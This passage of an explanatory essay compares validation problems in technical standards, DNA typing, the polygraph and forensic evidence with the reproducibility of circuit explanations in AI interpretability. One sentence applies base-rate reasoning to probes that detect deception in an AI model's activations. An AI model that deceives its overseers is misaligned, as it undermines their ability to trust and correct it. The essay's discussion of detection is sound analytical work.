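Clark says in Woods (2026), *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI*, that the Internet's designers in the 1970s were "just twelve dudes in a room". They didn't design a way to handle payments and never fully solved how to prove who someone is. Companies such as Facebook built their businesses around these unsolved problems. Clark thinks regulators acted too late and knew too little, and that governments are acting faster on AI because they remember this.

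A serious criticism of Collingridge's dilemma is that it makes knowledge and entrenchment sound like products of time, when both depend on what people do. People may learn nothing about a technology's social effects while it stays in a laboratory for ten years, but they may learn a lot from a trial with a few hundred users that is still easy to stop. It also matters who controls the technology. ARPA could replace its older protocol after more than a decade of use because one funder had authority over the network. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, since he advised people to prefer technologies that are easy to correct.

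### How long to wait: an illustration

A simple model can combine these considerations. The numbers are invented, and the model is only an illustration. Suppose a field waits t years before setting a standard, and each year without one costs w. The standard then proves wrong with probability p·e^(−kt), where p is the chance of error if the field sets it immediately and k is how quickly the field learns. Replacing a wrong standard costs S. The expected total cost is

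C(t) = w·t + p·e^(−kt)·S

A little more waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected cost of error by more than it adds in delay. The two are equal when k·p·S·e^(−kt) = w, which gives a best wait of

t = ln(k·p·S/w) / k

or zero if that is negative. With w = 5 and p = 0.8, the results are:

| Case | k | S | Best wait | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learning, expensive to replace | 0.5 | 100 | 4.2 years | 31 |
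| Fast learning, cheap to replace | 0.5 | 10 | None | 8 |
| Slow learning, expensive to replace | 0.05 | 100 | None | 80 |

In the first case, setting the standard at once would lead to an average loss of 80, and waiting four years avoids more than half of that. In the second case, the field should set the standard immediately, even though it is probably wrong, because mistakes are easy to correct. The ohm was close to the second case, since people could convert old results with one multiplication. A reporting standard for circuits is probably close to it too, while a performance standard written into law would be much harder to change.

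The best wait in the third case is also zero, but only because the field would learn too little by waiting to justify the delay. Standardizing immediately still has an 80% chance of being a serious mistake. The model assumes that the field must eventually set a standard. If it could manage without one, the expected loss of 80 from standardizing now would equal the loss from 16 years without a standard.

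The model also leaves out the possibility that the cost of delay rises as companies invest in incompatible methods, and that S grows as more people adopt the standard. It does not count any harm that a wrong standard does before somebody notices. It adds up everyone's costs, though the people who suffer from delay may not be those who would pay for a replacement.

The most important omission is the effect of a standard on k. In practice, a provisional standard can speed up learning, because people who follow the same rules can compare results and discover where the rules fail. Suppose that in the third case the field immediately issues a provisional standard that costs 10 to revise, and that using it raises k from 0.05 to 0.5. The chance of having to revise it adds an expected cost of 8. The field can then wait 4.2 years before setting the full standard, at a cost of 31. The total is about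 39 instead of 80, even if the provisional standard does not reduce the annual cost of waiting.

This works only while the provisional standard is easy to revise, and success can make it hard to revise. By 1992 the Internet was outgrowing the addressing system its designers had chosen when the network was small. The board that oversaw its protocols recommended a replacement based on OSI, and the engineers revolted. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who was then on the Internet's engineering steering group, replied that the OSI protocol had stood a reasonable chance, and that the board had angered people by choosing it before they finished evaluating the alternatives. The engineers defined their own replacement, IP version 6, in 1996. By then no agency could switch off the old version for everyone, and in 2013 the new one carried about 1% of Internet traffic.

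## DNA typing and the polygraph: measurements used as evidence before they were validated

A crime laboratory can report a false match that sends an innocent person to prison and never learn of the error, whereas the engineers who ran early computer networks soon found out when a protocol failed, because messages stopped arriving. To find out how often a method like DNA typing or the polygraph is wrong, someone has to *validate* it by testing it on samples where the right answer is known. US courts began to hear DNA evidence before laboratories had done enough validation, and government agencies have screened employees with the polygraph for decades without enough of it. Scientists fixed the problems with DNA typing in about ten years, but the polygraph still lacks the evidence to justify its use in screening.

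### A bloodstain on a wristwatch

DNA typing reached US criminal courts in the late 1980s, and some judges welcomed it enthusiastically. In *People v. Wesley* (1988), an early New York case, the court suggested that if the technique worked, it could be the greatest advance in the search for truth "since the advent of cross-examination".

In February 1987 somebody stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Police arrested Joseph Castro and noticed a small bloodstain on his watch. He said the blood was his own. Lifecodes, a private laboratory, reported that it matched Ponce's. Its scientists put the odds against a coincidental match at 100 million to one, according to The Scientist's *DNA Forensic Testing Industry Faces Challenge to Credibility*.

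Lifecodes used an enzyme to cut the DNA wherever a certain sequence of chemical letters occurred. A short sequence repeats at some places in the human genome, and the number of repeats varies from person to person, so the cut pieces differ in length between people. An electric current pulled the pieces through a gel, in which short pieces travel further than long ones. The laboratory then attached radioactive probes to the pieces it wanted to see and laid X-ray film over them, which produced a column of dark bands for each sample. If the bands from the watch lined up with the victim's, the analyst declared a match and used a database to work out how rare such bands were.

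New York courts judged new techniques by the *Frye test*, named after a 1923 case, which requires that the relevant scientists generally accept them. The New York Supreme Court, a trial court, found that DNA typing passed. The judge then considered whether the laboratory, Lifecodes, had carried out the accepted techniques on this sample. After a 12-week hearing and some 5,000 pages of testimony, he decided that it had not. Lifecodes had used a contaminated probe. It had tested whether the blood was male or female without including known samples of each, so nobody could tell whether the test had worked. It had also left two bands unexplained, although further tests might have shown whether they came from contamination.

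Lifecodes also miscalculated how rare a match was, because it used a looser rule to decide whether two bands matched than to count similar bands in its database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst accepts two bands as matching if their lengths differ by up to 3%, and that 30 of the 500 people in a database have a band that close to the sample's. A random person then has a 6% chance of matching. If the analyst counts only bands within 1% and finds 10 people, the reported chance is 2%, and the band looks three times rarer than it is. When the analyst multiplies the chances for four such bands, the full match looks 3⁴, or 81, times rarer than it is.

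Medical laboratories had used the same techniques successfully, but under easier conditions. They worked with fresh blood, could ask the patient for more if a test failed, and could run the parents' DNA alongside to help interpret an unclear band. A crime laboratory may have only one small, degraded stain from an unknown person. Barry Scheck, one of Castro's lawyers, recalls in Academy of Achievement's *Barry Scheck* that the geneticist Eric Lander had expected the technique to transfer easily, then saw that nobody had done the right validation studies. Expert witnesses eventually met outside the courtroom and wrote a joint statement about the evidence (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 2017).

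The judge barred the prosecution from claiming that the blood was Ponce's but allowed it to show that the blood was not Castro's. Excluding him was simpler because his bands were in clearly different places, and the analyst didn't need to know how rare they were. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was Ponce's, so Lifecodes had apparently reached the right answer, even though its tests had not given the court good reason to believe it.

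### One in 500 or one in 739 billion

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Genetic Witness* (1990) that DNA typing could accurately detect genetic differences, and that the remaining debate was about standards and quality control. *Genetic Witness* underestimated the problems with the statistics. The statistical chapter of the National Research Council's 1992 report, *DNA Typing*, describes a Manhattan murder investigation in which estimates of the probability of a chance match ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 739 billion.

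The first estimate came from counting matches in databases, and the second came from multiplication. A person inherits two variants, or *alleles*, at each place in the genome, one from each parent. A pair of different alleles with frequencies p and q has a frequency of 2pq, and a pair of identical alleles with frequency p has a frequency of p². The analyst multiplies the pair frequencies for all the places tested. In the committee's example, a person has alleles with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.2 at one place, 0.3 and 0.1 at another, and two copies of an allele with a frequency of 0.2 at a third. This gives 0.04 × 0.06 × 0.04 = 0.000096, or about 1 in 10,400.

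Multiplication is correct only if the alleles are independent. Suppose one European in ten has blond hair, one in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair skin. Multiplying gives 1 in 1,000 for all three, but the traits tend to occur together in northern Europeans, so the true share is probably higher. Alleles can also occur together if people tend to have children within their own ethnic group. An allele with a frequency of 1% nationally might reach 20% in one group. The chance of having two copies would be 1 in 10,000 by the national figure but 1 in 25 within the group.

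Geneticists disagreed about whether this mattered in practice. Some argued that too few researchers had measured how groups differed at the markers crime laboratories used. Others pointed to the FBI's database, where comparing 7.6 million pairs of people had produced no match at five markers and only one at three. But the usual statistical check for hidden groups was weak. In the committee's hypothetical population, the check would need nearly 1,200 people to detect two very different groups, whereas 22 would be enough if geneticists sampled each group directly.

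The committee proposed deliberately overestimating the chance of a match. Under its *ceiling principle*, geneticists would sample 15 to 20 ethnic groups, and the analyst would use each allele's highest frequency in any group, or 5% if that was higher. Until those samples existed, an interim version set the minimum at 10% and used the highest frequency in the databases already available. The table shows the effect on an invented profile with two different alleles at each of four places, where each allele has a frequency of 2% in all groups.

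| Rule | Frequency used | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 2% | 1 in 2.4 trillion |
| Ceiling principle | 5% | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Interim ceiling principle | 10% | 1 in 6.25 million |

Many statisticians and geneticists disliked the rule because it gave figures they knew to be wrong. The legal scholar Richard Lempert defended it in *DNA Science and Law* as a mixture of science and values, since it made errors favour the defendant. Most courts that discussed the rule accepted it for that reason.

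A second National Research Council committee dropped the ceiling principle in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), mainly because much better data had become available. The FBI had compiled allele frequencies from many places. Replacing figures for black people in Georgia with those for black Americans nationally changed nearly every estimate by less than a factor of ten, and using white American figures for Danes gave similar results. Differences between races were larger, sometimes a hundredfold. The 1992 committee had believed that groups within a race differed more than races did, based on one study that larger studies had not confirmed, according to the 1996 report.

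Analysts could therefore go back to multiplication, with the right database and some corrections, and treat the answer as uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction. If the estimate was 1 in 100 million, the true figure might be 1 in 10 million, which would rarely change a verdict. The committee made exceptions for close relatives and for cases where the suspect and the true source came from the same small group. Among American Indians, for instance, 1.7 million comparisons had produced two matches at four places in the DNA, while 58 million comparisons in other groups had produced only two.

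The ceiling principle was still a sensible temporary rule. As with the interim reference for HbA1c, the committee behind it knew that it was imperfect and in which direction it erred. The committee's worst mistake was unclear wording. Lander, who had served on the 1992 committee, and Bruce Budowle of the FBI wrote in 1994 that it had never meant to stop experts from also giving their own best estimates, but had failed to say so clearly.

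### The repairs that made DNA typing dependable

Congress passed the DNA Identification Act in 1994, and the FBI appointed an advisory board to set standards for laboratories. Laboratories that did not comply could not get federal development money. To use the national DNA database, laboratories must now follow the FBI's quality rules, which require them to run control samples that reveal contamination and to test every analyst twice a year.

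Laboratories also adopted a common set of 13 places in the genome, and the FBI added seven more in 2017. These markers are short repeated sequences, which a laboratory copies millions of times and then measures by machine. The old bands varied almost continuously in length, so analysts had to decide how close two bands had to be to count as a match. The alleles, or versions, of a new marker usually differ by at least four chemical letters, and the machine's readings scatter by only about 0.05 of a letter. An error of half a letter, ten times the normal scatter, would be needed to get a length wrong by even one letter. Two complete profiles match if their lists of alleles are identical, and analysts apply the same rule when they search the database.

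This change did more for accuracy than the use of shared markers did. Shared markers let laboratories compare profiles and pool their population data, but if the laboratories had all agreed on the old bands and matching rules, they would have repeated one another's mistakes. Direct sampling of ethnic groups corrected the match probabilities, and control samples dealt with the kind of failure in Castro's case. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers, also credits judges who insisted on reliability and the many biologists who used DNA for other purposes. Those biologists could recognize bad work, and their careers did not depend on convictions.

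The chance that two unrelated people share a full 13-marker profile is typically below 1 in 10 billion, so human error is now the main danger. A woman who worked in a cotton swab factory contaminated the swabs that German police used to collect DNA. Her DNA turned up in samples from more than 40 crime scenes in three countries, and police spent years looking for her. Any laboratory that tested those swabs could have reproduced the result, so repeating the test on them would not have revealed the error.

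Validating DNA typing for a single person's blood did not validate it for the harder question of who contributed to a mixture. If several people have touched a door handle, the laboratory runs the same chemistry, but their alleles overlap and an analyst has to judge who might have contributed. PCAST found that this subjective method was not reliable. It accepted some computer programs, but only for three-person mixtures in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

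### What a polygraph records

The Frye test is named for a 1923 case in which a federal appeals court in Washington refused to admit a blood-pressure test for lying, a forerunner of the polygraph. The court excluded it because physiologists and psychologists did not yet generally accept it. Employers could use such tests without a court's approval. Congress later banned most private employers from using them, after hearing an estimate that false results harmed 400,000 workers a year, but it exempted government agencies. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) reports that 62% of US police departments required job applicants to take a lie detector test, up from 19% in 1964.

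A polygraph records bodily reactions, such as changes in heart rate, breathing and sweating, while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Lying often produces these reactions, but so does the fear of being disbelieved. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if others already think them guilty or if they belong to a stigmatized group. The test is meant to measure deception, but the instrument records arousal, and researchers had no tested theory connecting the two.

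The National Research Council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, most of them involving mock crimes. It summarized each with an *accuracy index*, the probability that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The median in laboratory data was 0.86, so polygraph charts clearly contain some information about lying.

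The polygraph is almost certainly less accurate outside the laboratory. Volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose, whether they lie or tell the truth. Studies of real cases have another weakness, because researchers often learn the truth from a confession that the test itself helped to produce. A guilty person who fails and then confesses counts as a success for the test, but if a guilty person passes, the police may drop the matter and the error never enters the data.

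Screening employees is harder still. "Did you see the victim on Monday?" has a definite answer, but "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may worry a loyal employee who once talked too freely about work at dinner. The committee found that no agency had clear and stable criteria for what counted as a truthful answer to such questions. It also worried that trained spies could learn to control their reactions.

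### Ten spies among ten thousand

To show what this means for security, the committee imagined screening 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a polygraph. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supports. An agency using the test would still have to choose a threshold for how strong a reaction counts as failing.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees who pass |
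|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive threshold, the test catches 80% of the spies and clears 84% of the loyal employees. It therefore fails eight spies and 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees. Only about 1 in 200 of those 1,606 people is a spy, though a manager who knew only the percentages might assume that most of them were.

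The same calculation works for any test. Let b be the *base rate*, or the share of spies among the people tested, s the share of spies who fail, and f the share of loyal people who fail. The probability that someone who fails is a spy is

P = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The top of the fraction counts spies who fail, and the bottom counts everyone who fails. With s = 0.8, f = 0.16 and b = 0.001, P is 0.0008 / 0.16064, or 0.5%. If s and f stay the same, the answer depends entirely on whom the agency tests:

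| Share of liars among those tested | Share of liars among those who fail |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 36% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |

The polygraph could therefore be quite useful to a detective who tests only strong suspects, but a security officer who used it to screen a whole laboratory would mostly accuse innocent people. The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare, including the use of a probe to detect deception in an AI model's activations.

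Raising the threshold lets nearly all the loyal employees pass, but eight of the ten spies pass too. The test then classifies 99.5% of people correctly, which is less than the 99.9% an agency would get right by testing nobody and declaring everyone loyal. Suppose instead that the test still had to catch eight spies, and that half of the people who failed had to be spies. Only eight loyal employees could then fail, instead of 1,598, so the false-positive rate would have to fall two-hundredfold.

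Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up. If an agency gave a second polygraph to everyone who failed the first, and the errors in the two tests were independent, about 1 in 40 of the people who failed both would be a spy. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because someone who fails from anxiety will probably be anxious the next time too.

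The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. It said the test might deter spies or prompt confessions, though these benefits come from people's belief in the machine and could exist even if it did nothing. The Energy Department, which had asked about screening in its nuclear laboratories, cut its programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

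### A uniform procedure and a valid one

By 2002 the federal government employed more than 500 polygraph examiners, and agencies used set formats such as the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. A set format can make examiners more consistent in the questions they ask, how they score the charts and whom they fail, but they can agree that someone failed without knowing whether that person lied. Examiners improve their accuracy only if they learn which of their verdicts were wrong. In a screening programme they rarely do, because a spy who passes has no reason to reveal the mistake.

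The FBI's analysis of bullet lead had the same weakness. From the 1960s until 2005, its chemists compared the trace elements in bullets from crime scenes with those in a suspect's unused ammunition, to decide whether the bullets came from the same box. A 2004 review found that the chemists measured the elements reliably. But one batch of lead could yield from 12,000 to more than 35 million bullets, and different batches could have the same composition. More accurate measurements would not have helped, because nobody had checked how manufacturers made and distributed bullets.

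DNA typing was much easier to validate than the polygraph. A supervisor can take blood from two volunteers, hide the labels and see whether the laboratory tells the samples apart. A comparable test of the polygraph would need known spies who face prison if they fail, and such a group is much harder to assemble. The National Research Council also criticized the government for never seriously funding the underlying science, but it expected further work on the polygraph to bring only modest gains because the bodily reactions it measures are ambiguous.

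### Daubert and foundational validity

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an expert's method is scientifically valid. The court suggested five factors: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. More than half of the states have adopted similar rules.

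The list of factors is flexible and the court did not call any one of them essential, so a judge could be persuaded by a written procedure and a professional society without hearing anything about errors. The last factor also depends on whom the judge asks. In 1923 the court looked to physiologists and psychologists, who had no stake in lie detection, but bitemark examiners asked about bitemark analysis will generally endorse it.

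By 2016, DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted people, many of whom had gone to prison partly because of other forensic evidence. When FBI scientists used DNA to recheck hairs that examiners had matched under a microscope, they found that 11% of the matches were between hairs from different people. PCAST, with Lander now its co-chair, set out two requirements for a forensic method. *Foundational validity* requires studies showing that the method is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. *Validity as applied* means that the examiner can use the method properly and did so in the case, which was also the extra question in Castro's case.

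If every step of a method follows a precise rule, as in DNA typing of one person's blood, researchers can validate each step separately. Fingerprint and bullet comparisons depend on an examiner's judgement, so PCAST asked for *black-box studies*, in which many examiners judge samples whose origin the researchers know. The samples must resemble those in real cases, and the examiners must not know the answers. The researchers must fix their analysis in advance and have no stake in the outcome. More than one group must reach similar results.

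The number of tests matters too. Examiners with a true error rate of 3% have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 independent tests (0.97¹⁰⁰), so PCAST would have examiners with that perfect score tell a jury that their error rate could be as high as 3%. After only ten perfect tests, it could be as high as 26%. PCAST also wanted the rate calculated only from tests in which the examiner reached a conclusion. In its extreme example, an examiner calls 990 of 1,000 comparisons inconclusive and gets the other ten wrong. The error rate is 1% if all 1,000 comparisons are counted, but 100% if only the ten conclusions are.

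Tests with known answers can give very different error rates from experience. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to one error in 11 million cases, counting only mistakes that had been discovered. The FBI's own tests suggested a rate of roughly one in several hundred. For bitemarks, the false-positive rate was typically above 10%, and examiners could not agree on which injuries were human bites. PCAST noted that pseudoscientific fields also have standardized protocols, certification and codes of ethics, and concluded that these could not replace measured accuracy.

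### The objections of prosecutors and examiners

Attorney General Loretta Lynch declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations on what courts should admit (The Intercept, *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science Rejected by White House Report*, 2016). Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, objected that PCAST had created its own concept of foundational validity and used error rates to set a threshold for admissibility, while claiming to leave that decision to judges. The objection has some merit, because PCAST said it was giving only scientific advice but tied its two kinds of validity directly to the wording of the federal rule on expert evidence. PCAST (2017) responded to comments in an addendum, but this did not end the dispute.

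The Department of Justice's *Statement on the PCAST Report*, published in January 2021, argued that pattern comparison is not metrology, because examiners compare features by eye and give their conclusions in words. By metrologists' definition, "these bullets came from the same gun" is a nominal result, not a measurement. But researchers can still count how often nominal results are wrong.

The department also said that there is no single correct way to validate a method, and that PCAST had turned a list of good practices into a rigid requirement. This point is stronger for firearms analysis, which PCAST had judged insufficiently validated because only one study met its criteria. Several imperfect studies can support a conclusion better than one good study, but only if their weaknesses differ, as they did among the methods of measuring temperature that supported the case against Wedgwood.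 If most of the studies make the examiner's task easier than casework, adding more like them will not correct the error rate.

The department argued that an error rate from one study does not apply to every laboratory, examiner and case. An average is indeed a poor guide to one badly smudged fingerprint, but the remedy is to test examiners on smudged fingerprints, and PCAST had asked for samples of realistic quality. The department then cited the error rates in most firearms studies, around 1% or less, as a good measure of the potential rate of error, so it evidently thought that courts could draw some general conclusions from studies. The Innocence Project (2021), which works to free wrongly convicted people, replied that the department's statement misrepresented basic scientific principles.

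The department's last argument was that the defence can usually have the evidence examined again, and that laboratories already ask a second examiner to verify conclusions. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint belonged to an American in Oregon. A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, confirmed it, and the FBI held the man, who was innocent, for two weeks.

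## Circuit explanations: do two analysts of the same model agree?

An auditor can ask a second analyst to study a model without seeing the first one's results. The FBI did not take this precaution with its second fingerprint examiner in the Madrid case. For circuits, the sets of components that supposedly carry out one behaviour, researchers have mostly simulated this check by running the same software many times with different settings. The resulting circuits usually share few connections. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, since two circuits can contain different parts and still perform the same computation.

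### How to find a circuit

Many of these studies use a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

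GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of ordinary neurons. Components can pass information to any later layer, which gives 32,491 connections if one counts a head's three kinds of input separately. To find the few that matter for this task, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the normal sentence and measure how much it prefers "Mary" to "John". The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the gap between the raw scores that the model gives the two names before it turns scores into probabilities.
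2. Run it on an altered sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so no answer is clearly right.
3. Run the normal sentence again, but replace what one connection carries with its value from the altered run. Let the rest of the calculation continue and record how far the logit difference falls.
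4. Repeat step 3 for every connection, average the scores over many sentences, and keep the connections that score highest.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the normal sentence. If swapping one connection lowers it to 2.0, that connection scores 1.5. If swapping another connection lowers it only to 3.49, that one scores 0.01 and the analyst leaves it out of the circuit. The analyst then tests the circuit by replacing everything outside it with altered values and checking whether the model still answers "Mary".

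Testing every connection on hundreds of sentences takes a lot of computing, so faster programs estimate each connection's score. They multiply the difference between the normal and altered values by the rate at which the model's answer changes with that value. The estimate is good only if this rate stays roughly constant between the two values.

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit back step by step from the model's output. It has 26 heads in seven groups, which together find the names, discard the repeated one and output the remaining one. Unexpectedly, a few heads push against the right answer, and several "backup" heads copy the name only after the analyst disables the heads that normally do so. Backups make scores hard to interpret, because removing an important head may change little if another takes over. The circuit also failed the hardest tests the researchers set for it.

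### The analyst's choices

An analyst who uses an automated program has to make at least seven choices. For each choice, the table gives the number of published options that *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) included in a large comparison.

| Choice | What the analyst decides | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery objective | Which change in the output the connection scores measure | 7 |
| Ablation | What replaces the value of a removed connection | 7 |
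| Corruption | How the altered sentences differ from the normal ones | 4 |
| Evaluation metric | How to judge a finished circuit | 4 |
| Threshold | How well a circuit must do on that metric, which determines its size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | How to word the sentences | 2 |
| Seed | Which sentences to draw at random | 5 |

Few of these choices have an obviously right answer. To switch off a head, for example, an analyst can set its output to zero. But later components may rely on its average output, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the head's average output over altered sentences, because an average over normal sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that apparently trivial changes in how researchers switch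 components off can greatly change a circuit's score, and concluded that such scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit.

### 15,840 analyses of one model

Mahale asked whether a company could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. Mahale fixed and published a plan in advance, then applied Miller and colleagues' software library to GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. One of the seven discovery objectives crashed on the library's own standard task. The other six gave 15,840 combinations of settings, but no circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, which left 7,561.

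A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement. It named the part of the network where most of the circuit lay (early, middle or late layers) and described the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many components it used. Nine different statements came out, and these were the commonest:

| Statement | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
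| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Early layers, sparse | 6.3% |
| Four others | 9.0% |

If two analysts gave a regulator the two most common statements, one would attribute the model's behaviour mainly to early layers and the other would attribute the same behaviour mainly to late layers.

Mahale's main result is the *flip rate*, the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements. If N is the number of analyses and n is the number that give a particular statement, the flip rate is

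F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where the sum runs over all the statements. Suppose that five analysts each file a report, and that three name early layers and two name late layers. Then F = 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. One can check this by counting. Five reports make ten pairs, of which three pairs agree on early layers, one agrees on late layers and six disagree.

The *modal share* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement. In the toy case it is three out of five, which also happens to be 0.6. Mahale calls a claim *filable* at a tolerance α if the modal share is at least 1 − α. A tolerance of 20% requires at least four of the five analysts to agree, so the claim in the toy case is not filable.

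For GPT-2 small, the flip rate, or the share of pairs that disagreed, was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could not have gone much above 89%. The most common statement had a 41.1% share, far below the 80% needed at the loosest tolerance Mahale set. Changing the boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" left the flip rate between 70% and 77%. A simpler version for a person affected by a decision allowed only two statements, and 39.5% of pairs still disagreed.

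The circuits themselves had little in common, with a median overlap of 4%. Mahale measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit, so two circuits of 20 connections that share ten have an overlap of 10/30, or 33%. Some of the difference was unavoidable because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if the largest circuit contained every connection of the smallest, their overlap would be only 0.1%.

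### Metric and circuit size

Standardizing one setting would not be enough to make analysts agree. The evaluation metric had the largest effect, but even if every analyst used the same one, the flip rate would still be 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice left it above 70%, and fixing the random seed hardly changed it. The metric accounted for less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while ablation and corruption together accounted for most of it. A committee that looked only at circuit size would therefore have standardized ablation and corruption and missed the metric, which affected the statements most.

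The metrics partly measure different quantities. *Sufficiency* is what a circuit can do alone, and *comprehensiveness* is how much the model loses without it. Removing ten connections may be enough to spoil an answer that those ten could never produce by themselves. Some of the disagreement is therefore what metrologists call definitional uncertainty, since the analysts were not all looking for the same thing. The threshold rule also rejected 78% of the analyses that used sufficiency but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, so analyses using comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the statements instead of a quarter.

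Circuit size mattered more than any of the seven choices. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and cut the statement down from size and layers to layers alone, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The 27% is an average over very different cases. The next table covers six of the ten sizes and includes results for circuits that Mahale built from randomly chosen connections.

| Connections | Analyses | Flip rate, real circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
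|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All the circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement, but a circuit of that size covers nearly a third of the network and explains little. Random circuits of that size also agreed perfectly, because they touched every component. Among real circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, between 34% and 58% of equal-sized pairs disagreed, well above the average of 27%.

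When circuits were compared with others of the same size, the flip rate averaged over all sizes was 27% for real circuits and 42% for random ones, so the software was finding something real about the model. Without the adjustment for size, real circuits had the higher rate, at 73% compared with 68% for random ones. Mahale reports both results and warns that other studies of this kind could make the mistake of not adjusting for size.

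The study covers one small, old model and one task, and it discarded 52% of its analyses. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, a model of a different design, but had not run it as of August 2026. Many of the circuits also barely worked. The smallest gave the right answer on about 51% of examples and the largest on about 95%. A careful analyst would probably have rejected a circuit that was right half the time, so the flip rate may be lower among circuits that anyone would file.

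The filability rule is useful because a regulator can apply it without deciding which settings are correct. One weakness is that the company declares which settings count as defensible, so it could leave out those that give awkward answers, although Mahale would require a citation for each setting included. Another is that a high modal share shows only that analysts agree, and they could agree and still be wrong, as Regnault's air thermometers could.

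### Why there may be no single circuit

More careful analysis will not produce agreement if several explanations fit a network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network that computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for "A but not B" and "B but not A" separately.

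The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers tried every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had on average 536 consistent ways to say which logical step each neuron performed, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

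This is *non-identifiability*, meaning that the evidence and the rules for judging explanations do not single one out, however much data the analyst collects. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several logical operations at once reduced the number, but not to one. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the researchers accept that larger ones might behave differently, though they think someone would have to show why.

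Having several correct explanations may be harmless for some purposes. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An auditor who only wanted to predict the bank model's refusals could accept either of two circuits that predicted them equally well. But if the auditor wanted to know which components to monitor or change, it would matter a great deal which circuit the company had filed.

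Instability is a separate problem, and better methods might reduce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, like an opinion poll. In GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average, even when measured exactly. With a fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. Many connections then score close to the cut-off for inclusion, so a slightly different sample of prompts produces a different circuit.

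The test used *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the original prompts, with some repeated and others left out. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits from these samples overlapped by 56% on average. This is roughly a test of repeatability, since only the sample changes. Changing the method reduced the overlap further. In a version of Meta's Llama with a billion weights, some settings gave circuits that overlapped by less than 10% with the most typical one. But the circuits for the Mary-and-John task had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of examples, so analysts would also have been comparing circuits that did not work.

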